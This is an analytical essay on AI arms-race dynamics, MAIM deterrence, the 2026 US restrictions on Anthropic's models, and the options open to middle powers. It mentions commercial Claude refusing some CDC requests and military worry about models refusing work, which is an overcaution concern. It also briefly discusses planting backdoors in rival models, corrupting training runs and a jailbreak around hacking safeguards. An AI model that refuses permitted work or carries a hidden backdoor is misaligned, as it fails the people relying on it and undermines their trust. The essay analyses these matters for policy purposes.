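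The term "arms race" therefore describes American rhetoric better than it describes what the two governments are doing. That rhetoric could still start a race, because Chinese planners who hear that the winner will take everything have a reason to try to win.

### How a close race weakens security

Protecting a model takes time that a developer could spend improving it. Gekker and colleagues want public money for security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. A close race makes such measures even harder to justify.

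Suppose A is six months ahead of B. A thorough security programme would delay A by two months and cut the chance that B steals its best model from 60 percent to 20 percent. If B steals the model, A loses its whole lead. With the programme, A has an 80 percent chance of keeping a four-month lead, for an expected lead of 3.2 months. Without it, A has a 40 percent chance of keeping all six months, for an expected lead of 2.4 months, so the programme is worth having. But if A starts only three months ahead, its expected lead is 0.8 months with the programme and 1.2 months without it. On these invented numbers, the programme is worth having only if A starts more than four months ahead.

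This counts only the lead, not the weaknesses that a thief could find by studying a model A's armed forces use.

A leader that expects its best model to be stolen will probably hurry if it thinks a few months with that model would put it permanently ahead, because it can use the model before the theft. If it expects no such lead, it may slow down, since it would be paying for research that soon strengthens its rival.

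Fear of losing can also make people careless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but each player's own unsafe choices increased the risk to that player, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers concluded that a taste for risk could not explain the unsafe choices by itself, and that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also mattered. A real AI disaster could also harm people outside the company that caused it, so a developer might have even less reason to be careful than these players did.

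### The Racing to the Precipice model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins.

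The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team wins safely, the first team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher µ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

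Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. The result depends on what the teams know. Take two teams with full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2, whose capabilities turn out to be 1.6 and 1.3:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose complete safety. The stronger team wins by 0.6 to 0.3, with no risk of disaster.
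- If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that number. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.8, so the risk is 20 percent.
- If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one sees that its rival is only 0.3 behind. At any safety level above 0.3, the rival could still overtake it and have some chance of a safe win. The stronger team therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, and the risk is 70 percent.

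A leader that could see a gap of 1 or more would take full precautions, so knowledge sometimes helps. On average it does more harm than good in this example. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
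| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, it is always safest for no team to know any team's capability, including its own, but sharing what each team knows doesn't always raise the risk. With two teams and both e and µ at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when each also knows the other's.

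The model leaves out theft and sabotage, which matter a great deal in a race between states. Theft would narrow the gap between the teams, and when everyone knows everything, a narrower gap makes the leader take fewer precautions. The model also assumes that more safety always means less speed, although a developer with unreliable agents might work faster if it fixed them. Each team chooses only once, so no team can slow down, see whether its rival follows, and speed up again if it doesn't.

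### Stopping if the other side stops

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model in which rivals can watch each other.

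Two firms keep improving their technology until each decides to stop for good. Further progress raises a firm's own profits but also raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by the point where the added risk of further progress would outweigh the added profit, even for a firm whose rival had already stopped. But if each firm learns of the other's stop only after a delay, the firm that stops first lets its rival pull ahead, and racing can continue until disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm thinks the other is probably the kind that will never stop.

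Faster detection doesn't always help, because when trust is moderate it can tempt each firm to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Detection that is fast enough removes this problem. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may also apply to states such as the United States and China.

Their results are compatible with those of Armstrong and colleagues because the two models deal with different information. Knowing how close a rival is can make the leading side reckless, but a side that knows its rival has stopped can more safely stop too. A good agreement would therefore show whether each side was keeping its promise while revealing as little as possible about how capable its AI systems were.

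Whether a state should want such an agreement depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper rejects this case, arguing that its supporters exaggerate the gains and neglect the risks.

Suppose a state values being the sole leader at 100, sharing the lead at 50, coming second at 0 and a disaster at −100. If the chance of disaster is 10 percent, racing alone is worth 80 on average, more than the 50 from a joint pause. At 30 percent, racing alone is worth only 40, so a state does better to pause if its rival does. If the rival races and the chance of disaster stays at 30 percent, pausing is worth −30 and racing is worth 5, assuming equal chances of winning, so the state does better to race.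 But if two states racing raised the chance of disaster to 60 percent, racing would be worth −40, which is worse than the −30 from pausing alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a more detailed model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In a preventive attack, a state strikes because it expects to be weaker later. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that threats of such attacks could keep the AI race under control. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. Their argument has four premises:

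1. A state that alone had superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it controlled the AI or lost control of it.
2. Its rivals can see such a project coming.
3. They can disable it, by means ranging from corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre.
4. The prospect of losing the project deters a state from trying.

If all four hold, no state will make a bid for dominance.

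Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They think the danger would come from AI that does its own research without human help, because a small lead could then grow into an overwhelming one. Fearon doubts that such a lead would be fatal to a rival with nuclear weapons. He argues that no AI could give an attacker high confidence of destroying a well-protected arsenal, since the defender can hide its weapons, find other ways to deliver them and use decoys, and the attacker can't rehearse. If he is right, a rival's superintelligence would be very unwelcome, but attacking a nuclear power to prevent it would be a worse risk.

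Leaders may not share Fearon's confidence. Karl Mueller, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that their beliefs about AI will matter more than what it can do. Pruet and colleagues describe a change that could alarm leaders. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, it would bring a century's worth of progress by 2040, and a state that relied on hidden submarines as a deterrent might fear that they could be found.

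It is doubtful that rivals can see a project coming. Mazarr objects that intelligence about another country's AI will rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold, the point at which a huge fleet of AIs designs its successors without people. They expect superintelligence to follow months or years later, which would leave time to act. They add that vague warnings can also deter, since nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

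But AI agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies, and a spy would find it hard to tell when the work no longer depended on people. A vague warning about the power grid works partly because everyone would notice a blackout, whereas a government could cross the line on AI research without realizing it.

A state could damage a rival's AI projects, but stopping all AI development in a country is much harder. Hendrycks and Khoja point to data centres too large and hot to bury easily, weak security at most AI companies, and fragile chip supply chains. Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed that such buildings are exposed. But Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Sabotage might still slow a single project. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI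 Deterrence* that China could also stop the United States from trusting its own models by planting backdoors in them, or merely claiming to have done so.

B's threat to attack A's AI project may not deter A, even if A believes it. Critics at RAND pointed out that A loses about as much by halting the project as it would if B destroyed it, while racing gives A some chance of success. The threat therefore works only if A would lose more than the project in an attack, or would gain something by stopping, such as a matching halt by B. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still help if A raced anyway, because A would have to spend money on defences and might choose less alarming methods.

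Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide here, because a nuclear attack is a clear signal to respond to. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the MAIM proposal for mutual sabotage fails to meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their proposal doesn't depend on retaliation, because states would disable a dangerous project before it succeeded. They add that the threat could work even if nobody could prove who had carried it out.

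That answer makes the proposal less stable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would pay. Victory must be worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of the strike, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of success needs a victory worth about 122. With a 10 percent chance, it needs one worth 9,100. Secure weapons keep the peace by making the required prize enormous.

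The paper argues that an AI race has no such safeguard, because the loser can't retaliate. This goes too far, since a nuclear power that lost the race would still have its nuclear weapons, at least for a time. Those weapons also make it dangerous to bomb that country's data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and Stuxnet is an early example of such sabotage, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

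Delaney estimates the chance that the logic would work in practice, taking the United States as the leader. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if it did so, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. Small changes in the estimates change this result a great deal. It rises to 39 percent if each estimate is ten points higher and falls to 15 percent if each is ten points lower.

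MAIM is more convincing as a prediction that frightened states might sabotage each other's AI than as a plan for keeping the peace. Some sabotage is likely if leaders believe that a rival is about to dominate them. But the plan works only if they also choose the right moment, do enough damage and avoid a wider war.

### Keeping AI projects vulnerable

Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals' projects to stay "visible and vulnerable" to each other, and warn states against protecting them in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Delaney writes that supporters of MAIM might therefore choose not to seek the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch a project and disable it without missiles. They might also build data centres far from cities and military sites, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

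But an intruder who can disable a model may also be able to steal it or secretly alter it. A vulnerability left open for China would also be open to Russia, North Korea and criminals. If a government's armed forces use models from the same company, as the Pentagon does, they would be exposed as well.

A state could try to protect the confidentiality and integrity of its models' weights and training data while leaving its buildings and power lines exposed, sacrificing some availability. Rivals could then no longer stop a training run quietly with a cyberattack, so they would have to use more violent methods. The state's weights and data would be harder to steal, but an attack on its AI would be more likely to kill people and lead to war.

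Mueller sees the same conflict in other strategies for preventing attacks. A state can protect its AI projects, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals, but it can't make a project as secure as possible while leaving it vulnerable enough to reassure them. The ability to identify who carried out a covert attack, or to recover quickly from one, avoids this conflict because it makes a state harder to hurt without making it more threatening.

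Under Mazarr's alternative, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would disperse and protect its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also recommend resilience over trying to win or slow the race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a leading state could show that it will not use its advantage to crush others. These strategies protect military AI better than MAIM does, but they would do little to slow a race that had already become dangerous.

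### Restraint in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The American government responded by stressing competition. In the middle of the month, President Trump announced a new agency, AI Force. An introduction to the article by Lee describes the agency as Trump's response to industry leaders' calls for a slowdown. An announcement is weak evidence of what an agency will do, but Chinese planners who read this one would have little reason to expect the United States to slow down.

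Anthropic then took a small step on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

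Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. An effect this small is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors haven't agreed to stop. The delay could improve security more than it slows progress if Anthropic uses the time to protect its model weights.

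American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks but announced no agreement. Their presidents made a statement on nuclear weapons that November, but no public agreement between the two countries limits the training of frontier models.

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, but a British proposal does not bind either country.

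Outsiders could check some of these commitments much more easily than others.

| Commitment | What outsiders could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause in releases | Whether a new model goes on sale | Use of the model inside the company |
| Anthropic's training delay | Little without access to its computers and records | When training really starts |
| Disclosure of incidents | Incidents that victims notice | Incidents like the Medicare breach, which Australia had not noticed |
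| Independent checks | Whether inspectors get access | Models that nobody shows them |
| Human oversight | Written rules and named officials | Whether those officials examine what they approve |
| Mazarr's promise not to attack AI projects | Open attacks | Covert sabotage |

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, argue that ordinary arms control fits AI badly because military and civilian AI are often the same technology. Inspectors would therefore have to look into both a country's military secrets and its companies' commercial ones. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel whose members make military systems recognisably different, for example with special hardware or watermarks that others can verify. This would help with the problem Jervis described, of weapons that look alike. But a state can put a general-purpose model to military use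 after it is built, so the labels would be little help in detecting a state that wanted to cheat.

Chips are easier to monitor than models because they are physical objects and large training runs need a great many of them. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest ways to verify where chips are and to inspect data centres with the help of AI. Knowing where the chips are would make a large project harder to hide, though it would not show what the chips were doing. Tracking chips would also reveal less than inspecting the models, and a spy could use a model inspection as cover for stealing them.

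## Which states gain and lose power

Few countries have enough chips for inspectors to track. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites figures indicating that the United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. The fifty top-ranked general-purpose models all come from those two countries.

One view is that AI will concentrate power in states with frontier developers and large data centres, because they can use the best models first, run the most copies and deny access to everyone else. The opposite view is that AI will spread power to weaker states and armed groups, because they can steal or copy models, download open-weight ones, and use cheap AI agents for work that used to require trained staff.

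| Question | If AI concentrates power | If AI spreads power | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far do free models trail the best ones? | The gap grows | The gap stays small | Three to seven months |
| Who carries out serious AI-assisted hacking? | States with frontier developers | Small states and gangs | Mostly groups linked to China and Russia, but also North Korean thieves and a group that broke into six Mexican government bodies |
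| What does a customer do when a foreign government cuts it off? | Gives that government what it wants | Switches to another model | One short cut-off, which ended before most customers had to choose |
| Do forces with older models lose to forces with newer ones? | Usually | Often not | No clear case |

Two models can perform similarly on average but very differently on the hardest tasks. In July 2026, British and American government testers tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. But Kimi K3 took over a weakly defended test network in one of ten attempts, and many real networks are weakly defended.

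### Having a model and absorbing it

A state has a capability once it can run a model, but it has absorbed that capability only when its army or spy service works differently because of it. Absorbing it takes data, connected systems, and officers who can tell when the model is wrong. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that a military innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive or requires armed forces to reorganise. Few navies have mastered aircraft carriers, which are expensive and require reorganisation.

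General-purpose models are very expensive to develop but much cheaper to run, so for most states the harder part of adopting them is reorganising. Even the Pentagon finds this difficult. One official told Vincent that staff must run any work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to make them learn, because using AI is "a different skill".

A state that absorbs AI quickly can overtake one that gets it first. Suppose State A's army receives a new model on the day of its release and takes 24 months to put it to use. State B waits six months for an equally good free model but puts it to use in 12. B's forces will be using their model 18 months after A's model is released, half a year before A's forces are using theirs. B still can't run as many copies as A, so its best chance of an advantage is in jobs that need only a few, such as breaking into a particular ministry.

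### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The public could use Fable, while Mythos went mostly to vetted organisations, according to the German broadcaster DW. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lawfare reports that the department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards against hacking.

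Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to the British radio station LBC. Anthropic's other models kept working. The company said it believed there had been a misunderstanding, and that applying the same standard to its competitors would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

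The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June it issued a further letter exempting Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. On 1 July, 19 days after the order, foreign customers regained access to Fable, with tighter safeguards. That ended the ban for the public, but Mythos remained available only to organisations that Washington had approved.

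Allies received no special treatment at first. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The Biden administration had planned a more predictable system in January 2025, with preferential access for 18 close allies, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main rules took effect. Those rules covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, in his essay *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations and would not have been covered.

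The order proved that Washington can cut off its allies within hours, but it was a clumsy way to put pressure on any of them because it also hit American customers and cost an American company sales. An order aimed at one foreign government's accounts would be much easier to carry out, because the company would not have to check every user's nationality.

A government can weaken such power by using it. The United States once degraded the civilian GPS signal, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may now turn to Chinese AI for the same reason, and the think tank CEPA writes that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. Both are opinion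 pieces, and sales figures would be better evidence that customers have left.

A restriction also delays some groups more than others. In a model of AI releases, Commey assumes that strong attackers, such as state hacking services, take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute for a withheld AI model, and that ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, about 61 percent of the strong attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would have an equivalent. Small-time attackers, who have no other source, would have almost nothing. Commey chose these rates as a starting point and did not measure them. If they are roughly right, withholding an AI model preserves a great power's lead over gangs and small states much better than its lead over another great power, and it also holds back some defenders in friendly countries.

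### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The American government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products less than four months before it stopped foreigners from using the company's best models. The fullest account of the dispute over the agency ban is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Among other restrictions, the terms of use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding on each target. That autumn, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions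 but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

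The Pentagon justified the designation in a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. The evidence in court contradicted the first claim. Once Anthropic hands over a model, it can't see the Pentagon's requests, alter the model or shut it down. A backdoor planted during training would need no remote access, and the Pentagon's own tests could miss it. But any supplier's model could contain such a backdoor, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

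On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Nine days after the deadline, about a tenth of the classified work had still not moved. Michael told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. He had a reason to praise the replacements, but if he is right, the switch took time and effort without reducing performance. Meanwhile, other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. In April the company discussed collaborating on it with White House officials, and news outlets reported that the NSA and NASA had begun to use it.

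On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one of the designations and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

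That concern applies even if Anthropic cannot control its models remotely, because a developer can train a model to refuse certain work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic helped fix the problem, but a soldier in battle would not have time to wait for a fix.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. On that day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The designation that the appeals court upheld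 still stands.

The Pentagon lost seven months of work by relying on one supplier, but the supplier did not gain control over policy. Anthropic could not make the Pentagon accept its terms, and it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Hegseth could refuse because, as he told the company, he had many other vendors. Most of them are American. A country whose only good supplier was based abroad would have been in a much weaker position.

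The two disputes also differed in who controlled the computers running the model. The Pentagon kept using Claude for months because Claude ran on the Pentagon's own classified systems. Foreign customers lost Fable almost at once because they used it through computers that Anthropic and cloud companies controlled.

### The choice facing a middle power

A middle power with capable armed forces and good universities but no frontier developer can rent a foreign model, run an open-weight one or build its own. If it rents, it can connect to the supplier's computers or, as the Pentagon did, try to obtain a copy for its own secure network.

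| Option | Cost | Capability | Exposure to cut-off | Exposure to spying and sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent over the internet | Fees only | The best that M is allowed to buy | High, and within hours | The host can read M's requests, and M can't inspect the weights |
| Rent a copy for M's own network | Fees, plus tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for computers | The best that the supplier's government will license | The copy keeps working, but updates can stop | The supplier can't read requests, but may have hidden a backdoor |
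| Run an open-weight model | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Some months behind the best | None for the copy M has, but new versions can stop | M can inspect the weights, but may still miss a backdoor |
| Build a frontier model | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Probably behind the best | M's supply of foreign chips can stop | M controls training, but spies can still poison its data or steal the result |

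The estimates of what it costs to run a model come from Woodward and Rogoyski, who call them rough orders of magnitude. They also report that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If a run costs $300 million this year, M would have to spend between $2.7 billion and $5 billion on final runs alone to keep up for three years. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs another $3 billion to $5 billion. The true figures may be lower, since Kaplan says outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing power went into Claude.

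M can save a lot of money by waiting. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, a model that costs $300 million to train today will cost about $106 million in a year and $38 million in two. M could therefore afford to match a model that is a year or two old. But it could probably download a better one for free, so it should train its own only if it distrusts every open-weight model or needs something none of them provides, such as a rare language.

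Large budgets have not bought independence in AI so far. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it still relies on American chips and has accepted limits on its cooperation with China. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The European Union plans seven large computing centres for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). If each has about 100,000 chips, as the EU first proposed, the seven together will have about a quarter more chips than one American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has today.

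Whether M should rent a model or run an open-weight one depends on how likely it is to lose access to the rented model. Suppose the rented model is worth 100 to M's armed forces while it works, and an open-weight model is worth 80. Renting is better on average as long as the chance of a cut-off is below 20 percent. The chance is probably lower than that in peacetime, but it would be much higher in a war that the supplier's government opposed, which is also when M would lose the most by being cut off.

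Open-weight models also carry a political risk, because China could stop its companies from releasing new ones. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies signed a statement defending open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and the computers to run them, because nobody can withdraw a copy that M already has.

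For most middle powers, a mixture makes more sense than any single option. M can rent the best model for work that could stop for a few weeks, and keep an open-weight model on its own computers for work that can't. It also needs people who can test both, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. They think an older model is good enough for much routine defence, such as sorting security alerts and reviewing code. It would be less reliable against an attacker with a frontier model, so M would still have a reason to stay on good terms with a country that makes frontier models.

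### Regional wars and armed groups

Most research on AI and war is about the great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars deserve more attention because they could draw in great powers, give terrorists new skills, or push desperate governments to deploy AI they can't control. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Six outside states are involved in Sudan's war, and rival great powers now back India and Pakistan.

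They break the risk that a regional war becomes a great-power war into four factors: how often regional wars occur, how often great powers join opposite sides, how often that leads to escalation, and how often leaders fail to calm things down. They don't put numbers on these factors, so the figures here are invented to show how the factors combine. Suppose there are 60 conflicts a year, great powers take opposite sides in 10 percent of them, 5 percent of those escalate, and leaders fail to defuse 2 percent of the escalations. There would then be a great-power war about once every 170 years. If AI raised the share that escalate to 7.5 percent and the share that leaders fail to defuse to 5 percent, there would be one about every 44 years.

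Kempkey and colleagues make a good case that the danger deserves study, but not that it is nearly as great as the danger of a direct clash between great powers. They judge only whether AI would raise or lower each factor, not by how much, and they don't estimate the risk of such a clash for comparison.

Autonomous weapons and faster decisions may make it harder for great powers to restrain the states and groups they support. Dependence on a great power's AI could have the opposite effect. If a regional army rents its targeting model from a company based in a great power, that country's government could threaten to withdraw the model unless the army stops its advance. An army with its own open-weight model could ignore the threat. Open weights may therefore make weaker states more independent and their wars harder for outsiders to stop.

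Armed groups learn from wars as well as from software. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to the cartels later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. Kempkey and colleagues point out that human skill has spread this way so far, not knowledge of AI. AI can replace some of that training, but a group that wants a weapon still has to build it, as the makers of the Yemeni rocket did. Armed groups and gangs will probably gain more from AI in hacking and fraud, which need only computers.

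### Whether insecurity favours the weak

Insecure AI may help both weak and strong states. Even a weak state can afford the cheapest attacks on AI, and a strong state has more AI to lose. But strong states also have the best attackers and get the best models first. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites a report that the NSA has used AI to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

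Suppose AI is worth 80 to a strong state and 20 to a weak one. The weak state's attacks have a 20 percent chance of wiping out the strong state's benefit, and the strong state's attacks have a 70 percent chance of wiping out the weak state's. On average, the strong state keeps 64 and the weak state keeps 6. The strong state loses slightly more, 16 against 14, but its benefit goes from four times the weak state's to more than ten times. If the weak state's attacks worked half the time, the strong state would still keep 40 on average, far more than the weak state's 6.

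Insecure AI therefore helps a weak state most when that state has unusually good hackers and relies little on AI itself. North Korea is the obvious example, if the FBI is right that its hackers robbed Binance in October 2026. Most weak states lack such hackers and buy or download the same models as everyone else.

Middle powers could lose more than either. If AI were worth 60 to a middle power, M, and a great power's attacks had the same 70 percent chance of success, M would lose 42 on average. M would depend on AI almost as much as a great power does, but it would lack a great power's attackers and control over suppliers.
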